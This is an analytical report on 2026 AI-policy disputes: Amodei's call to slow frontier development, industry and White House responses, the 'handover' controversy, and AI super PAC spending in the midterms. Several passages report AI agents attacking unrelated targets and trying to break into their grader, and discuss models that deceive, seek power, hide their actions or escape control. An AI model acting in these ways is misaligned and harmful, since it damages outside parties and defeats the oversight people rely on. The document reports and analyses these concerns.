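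A day after the resignation, Paul Christiano explained why he had a similar fear. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, was joining the board of the foundation that oversees the company. He argued that once AI can do AI research unaided, each generation of systems will help improve the next, and superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Developers also train AI systems by rewarding them for good results, which in theory could teach a system to seek power and hide its actions. Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

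Christiano was open about his uncertainty. Mint reported that OpenAI expected AI to be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also said that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety work. A reader could disagree with every step of his argument without having to judge his character.

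### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. In 2024 he had wanted democracies to scale up AI quickly to gain a lead. He said two things had convinced him that more caution was needed.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Amodei thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars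 in damage. Because his forecast includes a timeframe, it is easier to test than most warnings about AI.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and training methods and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
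2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help with the parts that are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

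Amodei wanted companies to slow down, not to stop training models. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was, he wrote, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted companies to spend the time on alignment, on understanding how models work inside, on testing and on running their operations more carefully.

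This partly answers the hardest question about any delay, which is whether people would use the time well. But it is unfair to the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter said the pause was for writing shared safety rules and auditing companies against them. That work did not require models that could deceive anyone, and Amodei was now asking for much the same thing.

Amodei's proposal also affects his own company's position. Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Whether a limit on AI progress would help the leading company depends on how officials write it. Suppose that Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 90, and that without limits both would gain 15 points a year. If no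 company may go above 110 in the first year, the rival reaches 105 and halves the gap. If no company may gain more than ten points, the rival reaches 100 and remains ten points behind. Knowing which rule Amodei would support would therefore help readers judge whether his proposal is self-interested.

Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That is a question of trust, so Anthropic's incentives were relevant.

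### How other executives and Trump replied

Huamani (2026) collected most of the executives' replies in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* added Altman's first response and a later remark by Musk.

| Speaker | Response | Did he answer the argument or the person? |
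|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agreed, and promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI | The argument |
| Musk | "Dario is right", but research is unlikely to slow | The person, then the argument |
| Hassabis | The direction is correct and the details need work | The argument |
| Zuckerberg | Each company can and should pace itself | The argument |
| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Market forces are enough, and the worries are "made up" | Both |
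| Trump | "Whoever wins AI wins", and fears of a takeover are a "HOAX" | Mostly the person |

Altman gave the most detailed support. In a statement covered by The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, but that slower progress was worth accepting. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. He also thought companies could start without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Amodei emphasised losing control of AI, while Altman gave equal weight to the danger that one person or company might use it to impose a worldview on everyone else.

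Musk's support meant less than it first appeared to. Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of AI itself, whereas Musk later said research would probably continue at the same speed and companies could hold back new abilities from the public. An unreleased model can still escape or help build its successor. That summer, Musk made the more useful suggestion that competitors should spend a week or two testing each other's models before release, since they have the expertise and a strong incentive to find faults.

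Hassabis had already proposed an industry-funded body to set standards and test models, based on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Zuckerberg argued that companies already have good reason to be careful, because they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. This directly answers Amodei, who thinks commercial competition pushes companies to be less careful. The summer's incidents make this argument less convincing, because they happened at companies that faced the same liability. The strength of the incentive also depends on liability laws that companies try to weaken, as OpenAI had in Illinois.

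Huang said that new laws were unnecessary because a company would wait until it had something the market would appreciate. That reasoning holds for a product that disappoints its buyers, but it is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did at Hugging Face. *AI leaders clash over safety fears after Anthropic whistleblower says AI could* (Martindale, 2026) reports that he also called the worries "made up". To show that, he would have had to explain why Hinton, Bengio and many academics had invented them. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down, but his argument about markets is weak regardless of that interest.

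Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes that the winner would be able to control what it had built, which Amodei doubted. A few days earlier, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had asked whether he ought to envy another country for being quicker to build machines that it could not control either, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). Altman publicly replied to Trump that he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The reply was a joke, but it also gave Trump a selfish reason to cooperate, which might persuade him more than an argument about alignment would.

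The Chinese reaction was hostile too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This attributes a motive, but Amodei's words partly support it. He had promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, and he wants to keep restricting exports to China. A Chinese official could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still reject a slowdown that leaves China permanently behind.

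In *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, the columnist Albergotti (2026) revived the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts from other problems. He warned that "blindly believing" those who expect AI to kill everyone means missing economic and social risks. Amodei had listed serious economic disruption among his own concerns, so readers could take both kinds of risk seriously.

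### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
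- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Each company finds its own auditor, and they have no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

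Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang could all sign the accord because it does not limit the speed of development. Its opening principle, that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, is close to Zuckerberg's answer to Amodei. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step, but an auditor who visits once a year would learn much less than an evaluator with an office and a company laptop. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the controls into law later, which is more than Huang had conceded two weeks earlier.

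The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. The new term makes an already muddled debate harder to follow. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence in the usual sense of the word, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. If the government uses the same word for all AI, opponents can easily make the proposed ban sound as if it covers chatbots.

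In September the White House took a small step towards Amodei's third aim by arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) welcomed the hotline and asked for legislation. Amodei wanted compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier of AI. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Late that month, members of Congress were still calling for a pause.

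### Who was behind the backlash?

Many posts on X attacked Coxon, Amodei and the groups that agreed with them. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, tried to find out where the attacks came from. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he used AI tools to search for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluation group METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Each kind of post became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

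Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who consider safety fears industry hype.

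Johnston's analysis shows that people with an interest in light regulation were vocal, but it is weaker evidence that they were working together. He chose accounts because they had made these attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all critics had industry ties. A sudden rise in posts would also be expected after a resignation that, by his count, attracted 173 million views. Posts by worried people presumably rose at the same time, and that would not prove a conspiracy either. Better evidence of coordination would be payments, shared drafts, or the same unusual wording appearing in several accounts within minutes. Johnston could also have applied his method to accounts that warn about AI and compared the results.

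Some of the nine lines of attack were closer to ordinary disagreement. A person who thinks liability law is sufficient is making an argument about policy, much as Zuckerberg did. Criticism of METR may also be reasonable, because Amodei had named it as a possible embedded evaluator, and the public should want to know who pays evaluators and how independent they are. But calling someone a member of a doomer cult gives the listener nothing to assess.

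Johnston runs a group in open conflict with OpenAI, and he wants the regulation that these accounts oppose. By the standard he applies to the accounts, readers should know this before weighing his conclusions, though they can check the public posts he relied on.

Andreessen Horowitz and the other groups do not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. In the posts that Johnston describes, their side says that the safety movement is itself a paid influence campaign, which promotes left-wing or globalist aims or protects the market position of OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim about money has a factual basis. Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has paid for a good deal of AI safety work. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and that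 they deserve scepticism.

The rest of the counter-charge has the usual weakness of arguments about motives, since a grant doesn't show that a warning is false. If both sides published their funding, readers could take it into account and go back to asking what AI agents are likely to do.

### "Surrender human free will"

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, started another quarrel. It cited unnamed sources who described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. Critics told Mills that this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. The headline omitted the slippery-slope qualification and described AI leaders as clashing over "surrendering human free will".

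Amodei answered the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduced in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. People have long defended autocracy by saying it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, it would not justify giving up self-government, and the same objection applies to government by AI.

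Amodei was denying the headline. Mills made a smaller claim in the opening sentence, and Amodei partly confirmed it in his post by writing that letting AI do larger tasks by itself is often desirable and will save many lives. Readers who saw only the headline and the denial would have missed how much the accounts had in common.

Outsiders cannot check how widespread the view is at Anthropic. Mills wrote of a consensus "among some employees", which doesn't indicate how many. She also included a company spokesperson's reply that Amodei has often called for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi called her framing uncharitable and found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, also rejected the idea of a handover.

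### What Amodei had said before

Whether Axios described Amodei accurately depends on what "handing over" means. The phrase can cover three quite different arrangements.

*Automating a task* means a person sets the goal and can judge the result, as when AI writes a program. *Delegating a decision* means AI makes choices that nobody checks individually. For example, a hospital might let AI decide which patients go into intensive care, while managers keep the power to end the arrangement. *Giving up political authority* means people can no longer set the rules or take the power back.

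The remarks that journalists quoted against Amodei mostly concern delegated decisions:

| Remark | Context | What it would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order humans around (2024) | AI takes the role of a professor who supervises graduate students | Decisions about research |
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" (February 2026) | Society needs time to adapt, and in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse | Decisions about safety |
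| Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy (February 2026) | Adversaries might deploy them first | Decisions to use force |
| AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people (2024) | One possible future economy, with judgements that could derive from human values | Something close to political authority |

An AFP report in The Straits Times quoted Amodei's remark about leaders without mentioning professors or students, so he seemed to be predicting that machines would govern. Mills had explained that Amodei was talking about research. The report also stated that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. He did not address the two it quoted, but he did address the one about weapons, pointing out that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let its current models be used for autonomous weapons.

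The remark about distributing resources is the hardest to reconcile with his denial. A system that decides what people receive, and what they have to do to deserve it, has much of the power of a government. Amodei was speculating, and a democratic parliament could keep the final decision. Still, it was reasonable for Mills to bring up the remark, and his post did not mention it.

Amodei's post distinguishes between governing the world and automating specific tasks, but most of the difficult cases lie between the two. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the question of whether machines should govern from that of whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making. Ball had explained one reason in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and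 not necessarily the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems research, negotiate and invest better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of commerce and then much of their political power, without anyone having voted for it.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. In the first year, its managers can easily switch the system off. After 20 years, the hospital may have no doctors with experience of making these decisions, and switching the system off would lead to deaths. The managers would still have the legal right to take back control but little practical ability to do so. Critics therefore have a serious argument when they say that delegation can lead to a loss of authority, but they need further evidence to claim that Amodei *wants* that outcome.

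Ball told Mills that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but added that they "don't always think it's good". The headline also blurred this distinction between expecting humanity to lose control and approving of it. Someone who expects this may be spending a career trying to prevent it.

### Altman, the slogans and the stock market

Earlier in November, Altman had said that a cure for cancer would be a "terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose "all agency and control and voice in the future". He named nobody, but others took such remarks as digs at Amodei. If they were, they were inaccurate, because Amodei has never offered that bargain. Altman was also objecting to how the bargain would sound to customers. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately annoyed by talk of turning over decisions, because they feared it was feeding a public and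 political backlash against AI.

Amodei accused some AI chief executives, whom he didn't name either, of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without doing anything different in their products. The first claim attributes a motive. Amodei supplied no product comparison to support the second, but people could test it by looking at how long each company's agents work without asking permission, which actions need a person's approval, and whether any of this changed after the slogans appeared.

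He may be right about products, but OpenAI's safety cases, which Altman announced in September, apply to training and not to the finished product. The charge also does little to defend Anthropic. If every company automates work to a similar degree, Anthropic is no worse than its rivals, but all of them could be going too far.

Anthropic's shares had started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, as a photograph of the opening bell in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows. The timing suggested that Amodei might have wanted to reassure new shareholders and that his competitors might have wanted to embarrass a newly listed rival. But Amodei had been calling for democratic control of AI for years before then, so the listing cannot explain why he holds that view.

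The listing did make it possible to compare what Anthropic tells investors with what it tells the public. According to The Straits Times, its filing stated that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. That month Amodei was warning that this process could outrun human control. The two accounts agree on the facts, but the filing presents them as a business strength and Amodei as a danger. Companies that sell shares must also list their risks, so the quoted lines don't prove that Anthropic played the danger down. They do make it more urgent to define the limit Amodei proposed. He wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors "fully autonomously, without meaningful human supervision or understanding", but he did not say in that post how much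 supervision would count as meaningful when people write less than a tenth of the code.

### Who decides whether to build it?

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who had written about the campaign against SB 1047, raised a more basic objection to Amodei's claim to favour democracy. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argued that a democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such systems at all, and that companies had already made that decision for everyone. He cited a September CBS interview in which Amodei said he would give up the technology to "the right combination of governments". When asked whether he would hand over the company, Amodei backed away and spoke of oversight or joint governance. Either would take years to arrange, yet Amodei had written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027.

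This objection concerns political authority and does not depend on Amodei's hidden motives. Lovely goes too far when he says that no public would ever vote for AGI. Some voters might accept considerable risk in return for cures or greater wealth, and the result would depend on the safeguards proposed. Voters have also rarely decided in advance whether companies may develop a technology, but Amodei can hardly rely on that precedent because he thinks AI is far more dangerous than most inventions.

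Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had raised a similar question on 22 November, in response to a still unverified claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mills quoted Wang's line that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" as part of the pushback against Anthropic's supposed view. But according to Common Dreams, Wang spent most of the post warning the whole industry that superintelligence was arriving and that companies would probably have to leave their "default path".

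Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to. Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* quotes another part of the post, in which Wang found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Wang said he strongly believed a future with more human agency was possible but did not explain how. thezvi thinks no AI company can explain this, and that the only workable way to avoid handing control to AI is not to build superintelligence. Executives who reject both a handover and a ban would have to describe a third option in enough detail for people like Fithian to criticise it.

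## Money and messages: the AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Some of the people who argued in the autumn of 2026 over how fast to build AI had also spent a year trying to influence who would regulate it. Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate in the midterms on 3 November. Two networks of super PACs with opposing views on AI regulation backed candidates in both parties. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. They mostly buy advertisements, which have a few seconds to sway people who may know little about AI policy.

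### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compares it with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who opposed the industry and reward possible allies in both parties. Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First.

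Their public statements can sound alike. Leading the Future says it wants "strong and smart guardrails" that protect children, and Stewart also puts children first. They disagree most clearly about whether one federal system should override state AI laws, a dispute reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future wants the federal override and prefers light rules, while Public First wants stronger safeguards and more disclosure by developers.

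| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Affiliated nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Flow of money | The super PAC funds the nonprofit | The nonprofit funds the super PACs |

The last row matters because a super PAC has to name its donors and a nonprofit of this kind does not have to. Leading the Future's donors are mostly public. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The super PAC had reported raising $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, well below the $125 million it claimed to have raised in 2025. Unpaid pledges may explain much of the difference.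 Build American AI does not disclose its donors.

Public First is more secretive about its election money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in April that undisclosed donors had given at least $5.5 million to Public First's super PACs through Public First Action. Nearly $10 million more went to Jobs and Democracy PAC the same way between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, so keeping its donors secret fails the equal-standard test. Hiding a donor is less dangerous than hiding an AI model's flaws, as Transformer accepts, but both prevent outsiders from checking what they are asked to trust.

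### What Anthropic, OpenAI and their leaders gave

Journalists often described the campaign as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, but many reports, including Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), treated it as election money. The public learned of the restriction only in April, after a journalist asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with a law that stops government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the mistake, which made Public First look like a stronger opponent than it was.

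Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and this time stated the restriction publicly (Anthropic, 2026). The money could still help candidates indirectly. Such a nonprofit cannot make election work its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on elections. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections without breaking that limit.

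Amodei's own contribution, $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May, was much smaller. Five other Anthropic employees gave a total of about $2.2 million. NDTV Profit describes the network as funded by Amodei and other safety advocates, but his gift is less than 2 per cent of the $63 million that Public First says it spent. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in Molly White's online spending tracker, calls Anthropic the super PAC's chief funder, but the $3.2 million listed under the company's name came from Amodei and the five employees.

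Anthropic's share of the nonprofit's money is also easy to overstate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) shows that the group announced its total of more than $80 million on 30 June, three weeks before Anthropic's second gift. Anthropic's share was at most a quarter then, and at most 40 per cent with the July gift included.

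On the other side, the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity" and OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterms. That distinction is legally real, but voters could reasonably wonder how much OpenAI's president differs from the company on AI policy. His employees did differ from him. By the end of March, they had given more than $300,000 directly to candidates, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000.

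Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, their leaders and investors, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The donors were indeed few and rich. But the paper describes all of this money as an open effort to elect candidates, which does not fit Anthropic's restricted gifts, and its single total obscures that the donors were paying to defeat one another.

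### Why Alex Bores became a target

The largest contest between the networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer scientist, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to be more open about safety. He also proposed independent safety tests, plans for a possible "kill switch", and payments to the public funded by taxes on AI use and on shares in leading AI companies.

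Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores. He was then far from the favourite, so it probably aimed to do more than keep him out of Congress. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the decision with Fairshake's 2024 campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown, which warned other politicians against opposing the crypto industry. Bores welcomed the attention. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes him saying his opponents "sound terrified".

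Think Big spent about $8.2 million against him, by Citation Needed's count. Pro-safety groups spent more than $19 million for him: over $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, $3.3 million from a group funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, a group supported by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism. NDTV Profit puts Public First's share higher, at $15 million. Rogelberg (2026) wrote that "two AI companies" had spent the combined $27 million, but neither company paid for the advertisements directly, and nearly $6 million came from outside the two networks.

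Bores therefore had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher, which made the outside money on the two sides nearly equal. The governor and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, also endorsed Lasher.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39 per cent of the vote to about 35 for Bores. The effect of Leading the Future's campaign is hard to judge. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 per cent in November to 31 per cent the day before the vote, but Lasher's also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent. The attacks brought Bores national publicity and most of his outside money, so they may have helped him about as much as they hurt him.

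### What the advertisements told voters

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores was about AI. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Think Big criticised him at length for wanting to regulate AI at state level. Voters could learn from the advertisement that Bores supported state rules and that somebody opposed them, and this was a real disagreement between the two networks.

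The same network was less open in Texas, where it promoted a Republican, Chris Gober, as a "Trump conservative" who would encourage American technology investment, without mentioning AI directly. Later advertisements against Bores also moved away from AI policy. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that many Democrats dislike because of its work for immigration authorities, and for taking donations from its employees. Leading the Future's affiliates had themselves accepted money from Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

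Leading the Future's advertisements criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, although that was not why the group opposed him. A candidate's former employer is a fair subject for voters, and this differs from lying, since the facts about his career could all be true. But voters who found the advertisements persuasive learned nothing from them about the RAISE Act.

Public First could be vague too. In New Jersey, its nonprofit praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to tell him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", without saying which safeguards or what they would cost. Nearly every candidate could agree with that request. The wording also kept the advertisement close to the legal line between educating the public and campaigning, because it did not directly tell anyone how to vote.

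In his concession speech, Bores inaccurately described Leading the Future's funders as oligarchs "hellbent on preventing any regulation of their industry whatsoever". They would not accept that description, because they say they want a national framework. Bores could have argued that Congress had passed no such framework, so overriding state laws first would leave companies with fewer rules. That would have explained his suspicion without requiring voters to trust his account of anyone's motives.

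Voters also did not face a simple choice for or against regulation, because Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on government surveillance with AI. After winning, he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". The result is therefore weak evidence of what Manhattan's Democrats thought about AI safety laws. Newspaper readers probably learned more about the disagreement than people who saw only the advertisements, and Leading the Future's attack prompted much of the newspaper coverage.

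### The November results

The figures for the two networks come from several counts, which do not all measure the same thing:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million (NDTV Profit, no source given) | More than $63 million (Public First's own figure) |
| Spending for or against particular candidates | $37.3 million (Citation Needed) | $23.3 million (Citation Needed) |
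| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided (NDTV Profit) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

Independent estimates support the lower figure for Leading the Future. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that the group spent $27.4 million on primaries. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites WIRED's estimate of about $10 million for the general election, which brings the total to roughly the tracker's $37.3 million. The larger total may include spending on races outside Congress, such as the more than $2 million spent on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

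The gap for Public First is about $40 million. Some of the network's money went to other committees, including $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Issue advertising by the nonprofit could explain more of the gap. Without a breakdown of the $63 million, voters can't tell how much of it went towards electing candidates.

Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law, both won their House races with Public First's support. But several of the Republicans it supported lost. The two networks again supported opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Leading the Future had supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary, and Public First's Republican arm had spent more than $850,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to Moskowitz in November.

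Leading the Future's most expensive November defeat was in South Carolina, where Senator Darline Graham lost a seat in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million, according to most reports, though NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million and Citation Needed $5.2 million. The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

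### Why safe seats make a network look successful

Leading the Future had 41 wins out of 48, or 85 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First, but that does not mean its money was more effective. A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, can expect about 43 winners out of 48, or 90 per cent, even if its spending changes no votes.

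Fairshake's record shows the same effect. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only ten of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also spent little on close races in November. A week before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Most of the $50.7 million they had spent on primaries went to races where the outcome was in doubt, but 42 per cent of it concerned Bores alone.

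Super PACs have a legitimate reason to concentrate on primaries. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice in a general election, because most people already know which party they support. Primary voters can't rely on party labels, so an advertisement has a better chance of persuading them. A network can also back a sure winner to gain an ally in Congress, but it shouldn't present the victory as proof that voters share its views on AI.

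### How the networks and Molly White read the results

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He also told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, that Graham's defeat proved that being "pro-data center can't help you". But Democrats won across the country that night, including in states that had long been Republican, and most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. A national swing against Republicans could by itself explain Graham's defeat. To show that data centres mattered, Carson would need evidence that Graham did worse than similar Republicans who had not supported them.

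Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so its supporters need a broad coalition. This describes the network's advantage more than it defends its record, because 41 senators, the House or a president can block a federal law. Leading the Future could therefore lose many races and still get part of what its donors want, though it needs Congress to act to override state laws.

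White thinks the crypto and AI industries both lost. She argues that their super PACs won races "they were always going to win", while most of their money in competitive races was spent backing candidates who lost. She is right that the win rates are inflated, but about $170 million of the $250 million she discusses came from the crypto industry. The AI networks' largest expenditures had mixed results. Leading the Future spent more opposing Bores, who lost, than supporting Graham, who also lost, so by White's measure it won the more expensive race. Public First spent over half of its $23.3 million supporting Bores.

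Counting winners also doesn't measure influence. A losing candidate might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a legislator who avoids AI because of what happened to Bores will not appear in any count. On the other hand, Leading the Future's money did not secure the agreement of two candidates it had backed. Donalds supported state AI rules after accepting its help, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, called for "federal guardrails".

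The donors became less confident. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Ron Conway, an investor who had given $500,000, said in October he would not give again. The same month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. These decisions suggest that the donors were losing goodwill because of the campaign, which matters to their companies whether or not the campaign changed the makeup of Congress.

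### What voters think of AI, and what they vote on

Most polls found Americans worried about AI, but the questions differed a good deal. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, for example, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Later polls asked about rules, data centres and the balance of harm and benefit:

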